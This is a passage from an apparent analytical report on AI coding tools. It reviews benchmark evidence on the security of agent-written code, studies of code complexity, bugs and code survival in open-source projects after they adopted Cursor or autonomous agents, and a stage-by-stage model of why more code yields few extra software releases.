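More recent tests give AI systems larger tasks and measure the code's correctness and security separately. *BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on writing server-side code for web applications, using 392 combinations of task and programming framework. Even the leading models of early 2025 rarely produced code that was both correct and secure.

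Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a test called SusVibes from real security flaws in open-source projects. They looked for features in which programmers had discovered a security flaw and fixed it. They then went back to the version before the fix, removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the flaw. They ran the project's functional tests on the agent's version, along with security tests based on those that programmers had added with the original fix. The researchers checked the security tests by hand and revised any that would fail a secure solution merely for being written differently.

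The 186 tasks cover 79 kinds of weakness, in projects that average 236,000 lines of code. The agent with the most working solutions, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions contained a security flaw. The other 11 combinations of agent and model scored between 3.8% and 12.9% on security.

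SusVibes includes only tasks where human programmers introduced a security flaw the first time, so their original versions would score 0% on security. The benchmark is strong evidence that agents tend to repeat human mistakes when nobody points them out, but it doesn't show that agents make more of them than people do. The security tests also check only for the known flaw, so a solution that passes could contain another.

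Agents do much better on more routine work. Amplifying, which studies the choices that coding agents make, had two agents build new web applications in April 2026, then tried 33 harmful actions against the applications. Each agent's applications met about 84% of the core security requirements. If all 25 core requirements apply, an application that meets 84% of them still fails four. The framework mattered more than the agent. Applications built with FastAPI met 92–96% of the requirements, and those built with Next.js met 73–75%. The test covered only 12 sessions.

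### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The most recent scores on SusVibes-style tasks come from Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends the original test to 200 tasks from 108 Python projects, but excludes some tasks with unreasonably strict security tests from the scores. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives results up to September 2026. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

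| Model and agent | Solutions that work | Solutions that work and are secure | Secure share of working solutions | Working but insecure, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% | 48 |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% | 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% | 48 |
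| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | 50 |

The share of working solutions that were secure rose from one in seven with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to more than two in five with the best models of September 2026. But newer models also get many more features to work, so the number of solutions that pass the functional tests and contain the flaw has hardly changed. A team that merged everything that passed would take on about 50 such flaws per 100 of these tasks with Fable 5.1, and about 48 with Sonnet 4. The newer model would give the team far more working features, but the software would be no safer.

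Haynes notes that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were within 1.4 percentage points of each other in the share of their code that was secure, and suspects that the limit lies in the problem rather than in either model. Two models are weak evidence for that, even though Opus 5 scored about the same. One task does show why the problem is hard. In the compiler for the programming language Vyper, the safe and unsafe versions of the code differ only in the order of two steps, and both pass every functional test.

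The scores are also harder to interpret because the original fixes are public, and a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs removes solutions that it judges an agent to have remembered or looked up. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that this cut Opus 5's security score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%. Without the correction, Opus 5, the older model, would have scored higher. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) lists Fable 5.1's score as 36.9%, a difference of one task. Astra's score needed no correction.

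The choice of agent also affects security. Fable 5.0 produced secure solutions on 19.6% of tasks in Claude Code, but Endor Labs measured 29% for the same model in Cursor.

Veracode, another security company, has repeated a simpler test since 2025. The test gives models 80 short tasks in four programming languages, without mentioning security, and checks the answers for four kinds of flaw. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the average pass rate at 56% in July and described it as unchanged since testing began. The rate rose to 62% in October, which Veracode (2026) called the first meaningful gain.

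The results are less encouraging when broken down by type of flaw, as Vonk (2026) does in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. Models already chose sound cryptography about 87% of the time and avoided SQL injection, in which a database treats a user's text as a command, about 83% of the time, and neither figure changed much. The pass rate for cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's browser runs another user's text as code, rose only from 15% to 18%. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from the remaining type, log injection, in which a user's text can falsify a program's records.

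The best score has barely moved either. In October, Veracode reported 73% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, one point above the 72% it had reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier (Veracode, 2025), although its announcement gives the "previous high" as 68%. The average also depends on which models the company includes. It tested 11 new models in July and 18 models in October, so the six-point rise in the average could partly reflect a stronger selection.

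### Does asking for security help?

Veracode's test did not tell the AI to consider security. Zhao and colleagues, however, included a general reminder to do so in all their runs, and Endor Labs tells agents to follow security best practices. Agents therefore scored low on SusVibes even when asked in general terms to consider security.

Zhao and colleagues also tried asking more precisely, using Claude Sonnet 4.

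| Instruction | Solutions that work | Solutions that work and are secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent first lists the likely weaknesses, then writes the code | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the exact type of weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even when the researchers told the agent which type of weakness was a risk, it gained only 3.3 points. When it had to identify the risk itself, it listed about seven types of weakness per task and still often missed the right one. It also broke more features, possibly because it focused too much on security. A developer on a deadline would immediately notice the broken features but not the added security.

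A 2026 study of four newer models, paid for by the security company Checkmarx, suggests that this hasn't changed much. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that 83–95% of the models' answers worked, while 24–36% were both working and secure. According to Checkmarx, general security prompts and maximum-effort settings added little. Threat modelling (working out in advance who might misuse the software and how) followed by a code review did help, but it cost more because it used more tokens.

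Preparation helped Fable 5.1 avoid a security flaw when it was asked to let users of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, read the program's error log. In the original version, anyone on the network could read the log. According to Compagna, the agent spent 38 turns reading the project before it changed anything. It noticed that the easiest way to serve the file would skip the login check, so it chose another. The whole job, including the reading, took only 3.3 minutes and cost $1.66.

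Checking AI-written code for security flaws costs more than generating it. In Endor Labs' test, Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions for $672, but only 67 were secure. A team wouldn't know which 67, so it would have to review all 156. Haynes assumes half an hour for each and $100 an hour for an engineer, which comes to $7,800, more than ten times the cost of generating the code. The half-hour is a guess, and even a careful reviewer would miss some flaws. The high cost of review gives a manager who wants more merged pull requests an incentive to cut it.

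### Flaws in real projects

Benchmarks can't measure how many flaws AI has put into software that people use. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) was an early attempt to measure this by collecting Copilot's code from public projects and scanning it for weaknesses. This code is closer to real work than responses to artificial prompts, because developers had chosen to use it. But such a collection can include only code whose origin someone recorded, and developers who credit Copilot may not be typical. Scanning also can't establish whether an attacker could reach a weakness.

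Another approach starts from a publicly disclosed vulnerability. Researchers find the change that fixed it, trace the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them, and look for a sign that an AI tool wrote that change, such as a credit line in the commit. A confirmed case is good evidence that AI-written code caused a real flaw, but the total number of such cases is much harder to interpret.

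Developers can switch off the credit line, and code from autocomplete usually has none, so many AI-written flaws will be attributed to people. Flaws can also be wrongly attributed to AI, because a commit with an AI credit may contain lines that a person wrote or code that an agent only moved from another file. Security flaws can take years to find, and most of those that agents wrote in 2026 may still be undiscovered. Counts based on credit lines are therefore likely to be too low, perhaps by a lot. They would also rise as agents become more common, even if each line of AI-written code were getting safer. To compare AI with people, researchers would need to know how much code of similar age and purpose each had written.

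Zhao and colleagues cite accounts of projects built with AI that exposed secret keys or had faulty login checks, and attackers had already exploited some of these flaws. In a survey by the security company Snyk, cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, 56.4% of software professionals said that insecure AI suggestions were common. Neither source gives a rate of flaws in finished software.

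### AI as a finder of flaws

AI has also become very good at finding security flaws. The blog post *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at this task. GPT-5.5 was already generally available, so both attackers and defenders could use it.

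The number of recorded vulnerabilities was already rising before models became this good at finding them. CVE, the main public catalogue, gained just over 40,000 entries in 2024, more than in any earlier year. AI is likely to push the yearly total higher.

A vulnerability enters the records only when someone finds and reports it, which can be years after it was written, so a rising total doesn't measure how badly AI writes code. Suppose a program from 2015 contains 100 flaws, all human errors, and its maintainers used to find five a year. If AI helps them find 40 this year, the annual count rises eightfold although nobody has written any new flawed code, and the program becomes safer as they fix the flaws. Some newly recorded flaws surely come from AI-written code, but to find out how many, researchers would have to determine when each flaw entered the code.

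There is evidence of attacks on only a small share of recorded flaws, but the number attacked can still rise as more flaws are recorded. Publishing flaws may contribute to the problem, since attackers can learn where to look.

Finding a flaw makes software safer only once someone fixes it. If the maintainers of the 2015 program find 40 flaws this year but have time to fix only 10, the program will still have 30 known flaws at the end of the year.

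AI can also write patches for security flaws, but someone has to check them. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compared many combinations of agent and model. Even with the best of them, about 20% of the patches passed every automatic check but were still wrong. A maintainer who accepts such a patch may close the report and leave the flaw in place.

Sometimes a security fix is too urgent for close review. In December 2021, the maintainers of Log4j, a logging library used in a vast amount of Java software, released an emergency fix for a critical flaw that had been in the code since 2013. Within days, attackers were exploiting the flaw on a large scale. The first fix was incomplete, and the maintainers had to release more that month. Shipping the first one quickly was still the cautious choice, because waiting for a perfect fix would have left users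 exposed to attacks that had already begun.

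## Open-source projects before and after adopting AI tools

Open-source projects can show what happens to a codebase when a team uses AI on it for half a year, which an experiment lasting a few hours or weeks can't. Because their history is public, researchers can rebuild a project's code as it stood in any past month and compare the months before the team adopted an AI tool with the months after. Projects that adopt these tools often get a burst of extra output, and their code probably becomes more complex and stays that way. Little evidence so far suggests that AI-written changes cause more bugs than human-written ones once a project has accepted them.

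### A burst of output after adopting Cursor

The most detailed study is *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which covers Cursor, the code editor that most developers used in METR's 2025 trial. The researchers found 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Teams rarely announce such a change, so the researchers searched for configuration files containing a project's standing instructions for Cursor and treated the first commit of such a file as the adoption date. They kept only projects with at least 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), which filters out most coursework and spam.

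They then chose 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each project was to adopt it, based on six months of activity such as pull requests and active users. They matched each adopter with three projects that had about the same likelihood of adopting Cursor and the same main programming language. The final estimates use data from 801 adopters and 1,172 comparison projects.

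He et al. used a refined form of difference-in-differences. They used the months without Cursor to model how output and code quality normally develop, predicted what each adopter's figures would have been without Cursor, and subtracted the predictions from the actual figures. SonarQube, a static-analysis program, supplied the warnings and a complexity score for each project's whole codebase.

Projects added an average of 28.6% more lines of code than predicted over all the months after adoption, but the only clear gains came in the first two months. Adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month and made 55% more commits, followed by 14.5% more commits in the second. Static-analysis warnings averaged 30% higher than predicted and complexity 42% higher, and both stayed high after the gains in output had faded.

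The way the study dates adoption exaggerates the burst. A project's adoption month always includes at least one commit, whereas about a quarter of all project-months in the data have none, so the adoption month is necessarily busier than an average month. When He and colleagues kept only months with at least one commit, and then only months with at least ten, the pattern remained but was weaker. Matching projects on earlier months also can't account for a busy spell that is about to start.

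### Does complex code slow a project down?

He and colleagues suspected that the extra output faded partly because the code had become harder to change. They tested this with a second model relating lines added in one month to complexity or warnings in the month before, adjusting for earlier output, codebase size and Cursor use. Because output and complexity affect each other, they used values from two and three months earlier to isolate the effect of complexity on output. The coefficient was −0.718 for complexity and −0.588 for warnings, so more of either led to less output later.

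If both quantities enter the model as logarithms, multiplying complexity by k multiplies the next month's output by k^−0.718. Doubling complexity then gives

2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61,

a fall of about 39% in lines added. Doubling the warnings gives a fall of about a third. The paper's prose puts the two falls at 64.5% and 50.3%, which is too high on this reading. Logarithms are very likely the right reading, because the paper also works out how far complexity and warnings would have to grow to cancel Cursor's benefit, and those results fit only if the variables are in logarithms.

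Complexity rose by an estimated 42%, however, rather than doubling. By the same formula, that rise would cut later output by about 22%, and the 30% rise in warnings would cut it by about 14%. These effects come from separate models and overlap, so they can't be added. In the same models, Cursor nearly triples the lines added, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain. He and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. The near-tripling is hard to reconcile with the 28.6% from the first model, which is a reason to treat the second model's figures as rough.

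Their other explanation is that developers got excited about Cursor, ran into its limits and used it less. The extra output persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, which is consistent with this explanation. But developers are also more likely to edit the configuration in months when they are busy with the project anyway, so this is weak evidence that continued use would have kept output high.

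In the second model, most of the rise in warnings follows from the larger codebase. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity still rose by about 9% more than the growth in code would explain. So Cursor's users may not have produced more warnings per line, but their code was more complex, and they had more of it to maintain.

This split is less certain than it looks. The first model had already adjusted for lines of code and still estimated a 30% rise in warnings, so size can't fully explain why the two results differ. The second model also adjusts for the previous month's warnings, so it probably measures only the new warnings Cursor adds each month. If so, the 9% estimate for complexity could also understate the total effect after six months.

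### How solid is the rise in complexity?

There is more than one way to calculate a difference-in-differences when projects adopt at different times, and He and colleagues tried three.

| | Main method | Traditional regression | Separate estimate for each month's adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +18% | −1% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (not significant) |
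| Complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (not significant) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) | +2% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |

All three methods show more lines added, but the third shows no rise in warnings or complexity. He and colleagues point out that the third method is imprecise, because many monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects, and that it adjusts only for what projects were like before adoption. Imprecision alone doesn't explain the gap, though. Going by the published standard errors, the third method's 95% confidence interval for complexity runs from about −23% to +20%, while the main method's starts at about +27%. The intervals for warnings don't overlap either. Whether warnings and complexity rose therefore depends on which method is right, and economists have not settled when it helps to adjust for things that change after adoption. In an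 appendix, He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results.

Other checks suggest that the effect is real. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits, and in projects with no sign of other AI tools. If the correlation were spurious, there would be no obvious reason for it to grow with heavier use.

That second check matters because adopters could be identified only if they had committed a configuration file. Some of the comparison projects surely used Copilot or ChatGPT undetected, and 382 of the adopters may have used another AI tool. The estimates therefore compare Cursor with the ordinary mix of tools in 2024 and 2025, rather than with work done without AI. Undetected AI use in the comparison projects would tend to make the effects look smaller. But teams that commit a configuration file may rely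 on the tool more than most, which would make the effects look larger than they are for a typical user.

Most adopters were small projects, with a median of three contributors and 51 stars. A company with required reviews and a dedicated testing team might catch more of the complexity before merging the code, or its developers might keep using the tool long after volunteers would have stopped.

Warnings are also a poor measure of defects. In a sample of 195,010 warnings from the adopting projects, new warnings rose from about 132 per project per month before adoption to 244 after it. Of the 112 extra, only about 4 concerned security or errors in logic. Many of the others concerned naming, style, leftover code or deep nesting. Warnings about outdated ways of calling other software fell, perhaps because the models had learned from recent code. This sample has no comparison group, and SonarQube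 sometimes deletes resolved warnings from its records of older versions, which makes the earlier months look cleaner than they were. The sample still suggests that a 30% rise in warnings mostly reflects code that is more tiresome to read, along with a small number of possible bugs.

### Projects that turn to autonomous agents

Three members of the same team, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), followed up with *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, a study of coding agents that submit their own pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent, which in most cases came in mid-2025. They separated projects with no trace of an earlier AI code editor from projects that already had one.

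| Average change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Share of comment lines | +4% (not significant) | +22% |

The paper summarises these results as rises of roughly 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity, where the complexity figure is the average of the two groups. Only projects new to AI got much faster. Their lines added tripled in the first month and were still at least 49% above the prediction six months later. The other group gained slightly at first, but by the sixth month it was adding 61% fewer lines than predicted.

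The first group's lasting speed gain can't be fairly compared with Cursor's brief one, because Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents. A team that tried an agent three times and gave up would count as an adopter in a study like the one on Cursor, but not in theirs. Their sample therefore leans towards teams that had reason to continue.

The second group is more interesting for code quality because its complexity rose even though its output didn't. If that is right, agents make code more complex for reasons that have little to do with the amount of code produced. But the group had only 73 comparison projects, and its complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning. The code in these projects may have become more complex even without agents,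 perhaps because the projects were taking on harder work.

The study shows that the pattern isn't unique to Cursor, but it doesn't independently confirm the Cursor results. All three of its researchers worked on the earlier study, and they used the same measuring program and main statistical method. They don't report results from the method that made the rise in complexity disappear.

Few volunteer projects have a manager who sets output targets. If code complexity also rises in these projects after they adopt AI tools, an AI mandate can't be the only cause, and companies that add a mandate would be doing so with a tool that already tends to increase complexity.

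Repeating these studies with the agents of late 2026 will be hard because researchers are running out of projects they can plausibly treat as non-adopters for comparison. Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in about three-quarters of projects started after August 2025.

### Who does the extra review

The burden of accepting more code falls on particular people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, by Feiyang Xu and colleagues at Tilburg University, studies this using Copilot's restricted preview, released in June 2021. GitHub initially endorsed Copilot for only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers examined 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft, whose employees were among the most likely to have access. They compared projects in the five languages with projects in others, such as Java and C#, from a year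 before the preview to a year after it.

Projects in the endorsed languages added 17.7% more lines of code and received 4.3% more pull requests. With the number of pull requests held constant, they also needed 2.4% more rework, measured by the commits people added to a pull request after submitting it. This effect is small, and it covers problems that people dealt with before the merge, so it reflects the work of reviewers and contributors more than debt left in the code.

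The change in who did what was much larger. The quarter of contributors who had been most active before the preview made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. By the researchers' estimate, an experienced contributor had about 10 more pull requests to review each year and made 164 fewer commits. (The paper also mentions a 42.9% fall relative to other contributors, but its own coefficient of −0.357 works out at 30%.)

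Some of this shift may have nothing to do with Copilot. Xu and colleagues grouped people by how much they had committed in the earlier period, and people tend to return to their usual level of activity after an unusually busy or quiet year. The main equation has no separate term for this tendency. The rise in reviews is harder to explain this way, because the same tendency would probably have reduced the busiest people's reviews as well, but the rise is only weakly significant in the main model. Xu and colleagues also knew only which languages Copilot supported, not which contributors used it.

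The direction of the result is still plausible, and it fits what happens when contributions become easy to write but not to judge. The tool was autocomplete from 2021, and an agent can send a maintainer far more code in an afternoon than a contributor using that tool could.

### How long AI-written code lasts

GitClear's reports of rising churn and duplication have no control group, so they can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in the same years. The controlled studies offer little support for the company's warning about duplication, since neither the Cursor study nor the one on agents found a significant rise in the share of duplicated lines. They could have missed short copies, though, because SonarQube usually ignores a copy shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens. The pasted discount calculation at the online shop, for example, might well be too short to count.

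Researchers who tracked individual AI-written lines found conflicting evidence on churn. Popescu and colleagues compared human developers with five agents by checking whether the lines in a pull request's first commit were unchanged up to three weeks later. Human commits kept all their lines more often than commits from any of the agents, though the differences were small. Xia and Miller followed lines in 182 projects for up to a year and found that agent-written and human-written lines disappeared at similar rates.

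Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, examined why such studies disagree. They analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects in 88 defensible ways. Almost all the analyses suggested that code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasts at least as long as human code. In projects with both kinds, Copilot's lines were about a third less likely than human lines to change at any given time.

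Of 22 analyses that compared code across projects, 15 showed developers changing lines by Devin, a fully autonomous agent, sooner than human lines when every line counted as separate evidence. But a single decision can rewrite 5,000 lines in one commit, so the lines are not independent. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines from the same project as related, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Within the same projects, the data were consistent with Devin's lines changing anywhere from 60% less often to twice as often as human lines.

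A line of code can last because it works, but also because nobody uses that feature or nobody understands the code well enough to change it. Survival is therefore a useful measure of quality only alongside the reasons for changes, which are easy to misjudge from commit messages. Xia and Miller found that agent-written code received more bug fixes than human-written code, but Rahman and colleagues found that this kind of result can depend on how a study sorts the messages. A simple keyword rule, for example, counts "fix code style" as a bug fix. When Rahman and colleagues used language models to sort the changes and corrected for the models' errors, about one change in four fixed a defect, whether a person, a supervised agent or Devin had written the original code.

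### Warnings and bugs in AI-written changes

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on code immediately before and after each of 302,600 commits with a credit to one of five AI tools. The commits came from 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars. About 9% of them introduced at least one detectable problem, and those commits averaged more than 17 problems each, for a total of 484,366.

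Nearly nine in ten of the problems were "code smells", signs of poor maintainability such as unused variables or code that silently ignores every error. The rest were more serious. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. However, they introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. This supports the view that AI is good at tidying up but less reliable when a change requires understanding how the program behaves. The comparison slightly favors AI, because Liu and colleagues counted a new problem only if it was on a line the commit had changed. They counted any old problem that disappeared as fixed, even if it disappeared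 because the agent deleted the code around it.

Of the traceable problems, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). This suggests that most problems that disappear do so early and the rest tend to stay, though the older problems came from different projects and earlier tools. In a hand-checked sample, about 14% of the reported problems were false alarms.

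Liu and colleagues give no matching figures for human commits, so their results do not show whether people would have done better, or whether a 9% rate is high, low or normal for these projects. They also had to rely on visible credits to identify AI use, and autocomplete rarely leaves any.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, did make that comparison for actual bugs. They took 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people from the same popular Python projects and the same periods. To find the pull requests that had introduced bugs, they searched for later commits whose messages suggested a bug fix, then traced the repaired lines back to the change that had introduced them. They divided each project's period of agent use into four parts. In all four, a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones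 had introduced a bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and it was tiny there too.

This is the best evidence that agents' merged code isn't unusually buggy, but it is not very strong. In an earlier test of the tracing program, only 39% of the changes it flagged had caused the bug, and it missed a third of the changes that did cause bugs. Errors this large can easily hide a moderate difference in how often agents and people introduce bugs.

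The agents' pull requests were easier than the human ones and more heavily filtered. Agents worked mostly on repetitive, well-defined tasks such as documentation and dependency updates, where there is less to break. Maintainers merged about 85% of human pull requests, but only 77% of those from agents overall and 38% of Devin's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compared five agents with human developers in the same projects, similarly found that the agents differed more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance. The reviewers' filtering partly explains the agents' low bug rate, which could rise if reviewers had less time for each change.

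Complexity and bugs may therefore be following different trends. Tests and reviewers stop many of the changes that break something, but they are less likely to stop a tangled function that works. If complexity does make later changes riskier, the bugs it causes may appear in other people's commits a year or two from now. A method that traces each bug to the last person who edited the line would attribute those bugs to the later contributors.

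## From code written to software released

Extra code doesn't help customers until somebody releases it. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through each stage from writing code to publishing a release, and found that most of the gain from AI is lost before release. Together, the AI tools raised commits by about 180%, the number of projects people worked on by about 50%, and releases by about 30%.

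### Gains at each stage

The table gives adopters' average gain over similar developers from a year earlier, measured 21–30 weeks after adoption, when the first rush of experimenting had mostly passed.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
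| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

For commits, the rounded running total is 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents as well, and 180% with all three.

The study did not follow anyone from using no AI to using all three tools. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the other figures come from people who started using agents in 2025. Multiplying the gains instead of adding them would give about 280% for commits and 33% for releases, so the gap between commits and releases appears with either method.

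AI tools tend to write wordy code, which inflates the count of lines but not of commits or pull requests. The average commit did not get shorter, which suggests that developers were not making more commits just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

Autonomous agents increased pull requests more than commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves. They can't publish releases, so the study has no release figure for them. Some of their work probably still counts towards the 20%, because the estimates for interactive agents include many developers who also used autonomous ones.

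### Doubts about the 30%

The release figure is an indirect measure of how often software is released. For each developer, Demirer and colleagues took the projects the developer had contributed to in the previous twelve weeks and counted how many published a release that week. A developer who contributes to more projects therefore gets credit for more releases, even if other people published them and no project released more often. Interactive agents raised the number of projects people worked on by 26%, which could account for the whole 20% rise in releases. The measure also misses some increases in release frequency, because a project that publishes five releases in one week counts only once.

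The check against non-AI tools is also less reassuring for releases than for commits. One of those tools was Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits, far below the 109% for interactive agents. But their releases rose by 12%, slightly more than with autocomplete and over half as much as with interactive agents. Some of that 12% may not be bias, since Docker may help people release software, but it's still possible that autocomplete added no releases.

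The percentages also give light users as much weight as heavy ones. Suppose one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4, and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 12% more commits. Among the 10% of developers with the most releases before adopting agents, the number of releases did not change.

Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. The tools attract different people, so this difference is weak evidence that one is better than another.

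In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimate a much smaller gain in output. They used a program trained to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US and raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%.

That is the gain associated with an average level of AI use, not the change when someone adopts a tool. In their preprint, Daniotti and colleagues (2025) used data that ended in 2024, before agents spread, so the fairest comparison is with the 36% for autocomplete, which is still ten times as high. They acknowledged that errors in detecting AI code probably made their estimate too low. Light users' large percentage gains may explain part of the difference, but I know of no full explanation.

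The two teams also report different findings about who benefits. Daniotti and colleagues found significant gains only for experienced developers, while Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers. Both could be right, since an experienced developer may rarely publish anything on GitHub.

The GitHub data cover only public projects and end in March 2026. According to GitHub's internal records for November 2025, public activity revealed only 24% of the people using its autonomous agent, though it captured 73% of those people's use. Everyone in the study had adopted their tool by the end of 2025. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits grew sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025, so current tools may well have larger effects. The study also does not measure code quality directly.

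Microsoft, which sells Copilot, supplied some of the data, and Demirer and colleagues disclose that two of them are paid research consultants for the company. However, a 10% gain in releases does little to promote autocomplete.

### Why much more code means few more releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of production in six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing changes or deciding which ones belong together. If an agent triples the online shop's pull requests but the only reviewer has no more time, the shop can't merge three times as many without lowering its standards.

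Suppose the stage below produces A times as much as before, while human effort stays the same. Output at the next stage is then multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the stage below produces 1% more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra material from below can replace human effort. If σ is zero, the extra material can't replace any effort, and output doesn't rise. If σ is 1 or more, output can grow without limit as material from below increases.

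The study's estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Take θ = 0.5 as an illustration. If the stage below doubles its output, A^ρ is 2^−3, or 0.125, and the next stage's output is multiplied by

(0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21.

That is a gain of 21%. The table adds the results for 0.75, the value of θ that best fits the autocomplete data.

| Output of the stage below | Gain at the next stage, θ = 0.5 | Gain at the next stage, θ = 0.75 |
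|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 21% | 43% |
| Rises tenfold | 26% | 59% |
| Rises without limit | 26% | 59% |

The limit gets much tighter over the five steps from lines of code to releases. With the fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete more than tripled the number of lines, which already brings the model's gain in releases close to that limit.

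Agents can exceed this limit because they also help with the stages after coding. Demirer and colleagues used the model to predict the effects of interactive agents, assuming that these tools only wrote lines of code. Its predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two-thirds too low. The limit should therefore rise as AI takes over more of the reviewing, testing and releasing.

I would treat 0.25 as a rough illustration, because it comes from fitting two numbers to five results and assumes that every stage works the same way. The formula also holds human effort fixed, although a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. Gains among Docker adopters shrank in a similar way, from 183% for lines of code to 23% for commits and 12% for releases, so some of the decline may have nothing to do with AI or human bottlenecks. A busy developer can easily write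 three times as many lines in a week, but has less reason to publish three times as many releases.

### Where pressure would fall

Once writing code takes little effort, a company that wants to ship more has to get more code through the later stages, and the easiest way may be to speed up or skip review. This is an inference from the study's model, since the study doesn't examine pressure for output.

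The formula shows how strong this incentive could become. With θ = 0.5 and no AI, doubling the human effort at a stage raises its output by 21%, as does doubling the material from below. A tenfold rise in that material raises output to 1.26 times its original level. Doubling the human effort then raises it to 2.51 times the original level, a gain of almost 100%.

A company could hire twice as many reviewers, give the existing ones better tools, or tell them to approve twice as many changes an hour. All three might produce the same number of releases this quarter, but the last costs nothing up front and lets more faults through.

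The model treats unreviewed AI output as worthless, so it leaves out the temptation to skip review. In practice, unreviewed code often works well enough to ship. The shop's order page would count as a release even though it shows customers one another's addresses.

Pressure could also lead companies to improve the later stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams and more resources for merging, releasing and maintaining software. The model does not show that review is the main bottleneck. If a finished feature is waiting for a manager's decision, hurrying the reviewer won't get it to customers sooner. Finding out whether reviews have become less thorough would require company records.

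### More new apps, but little more use

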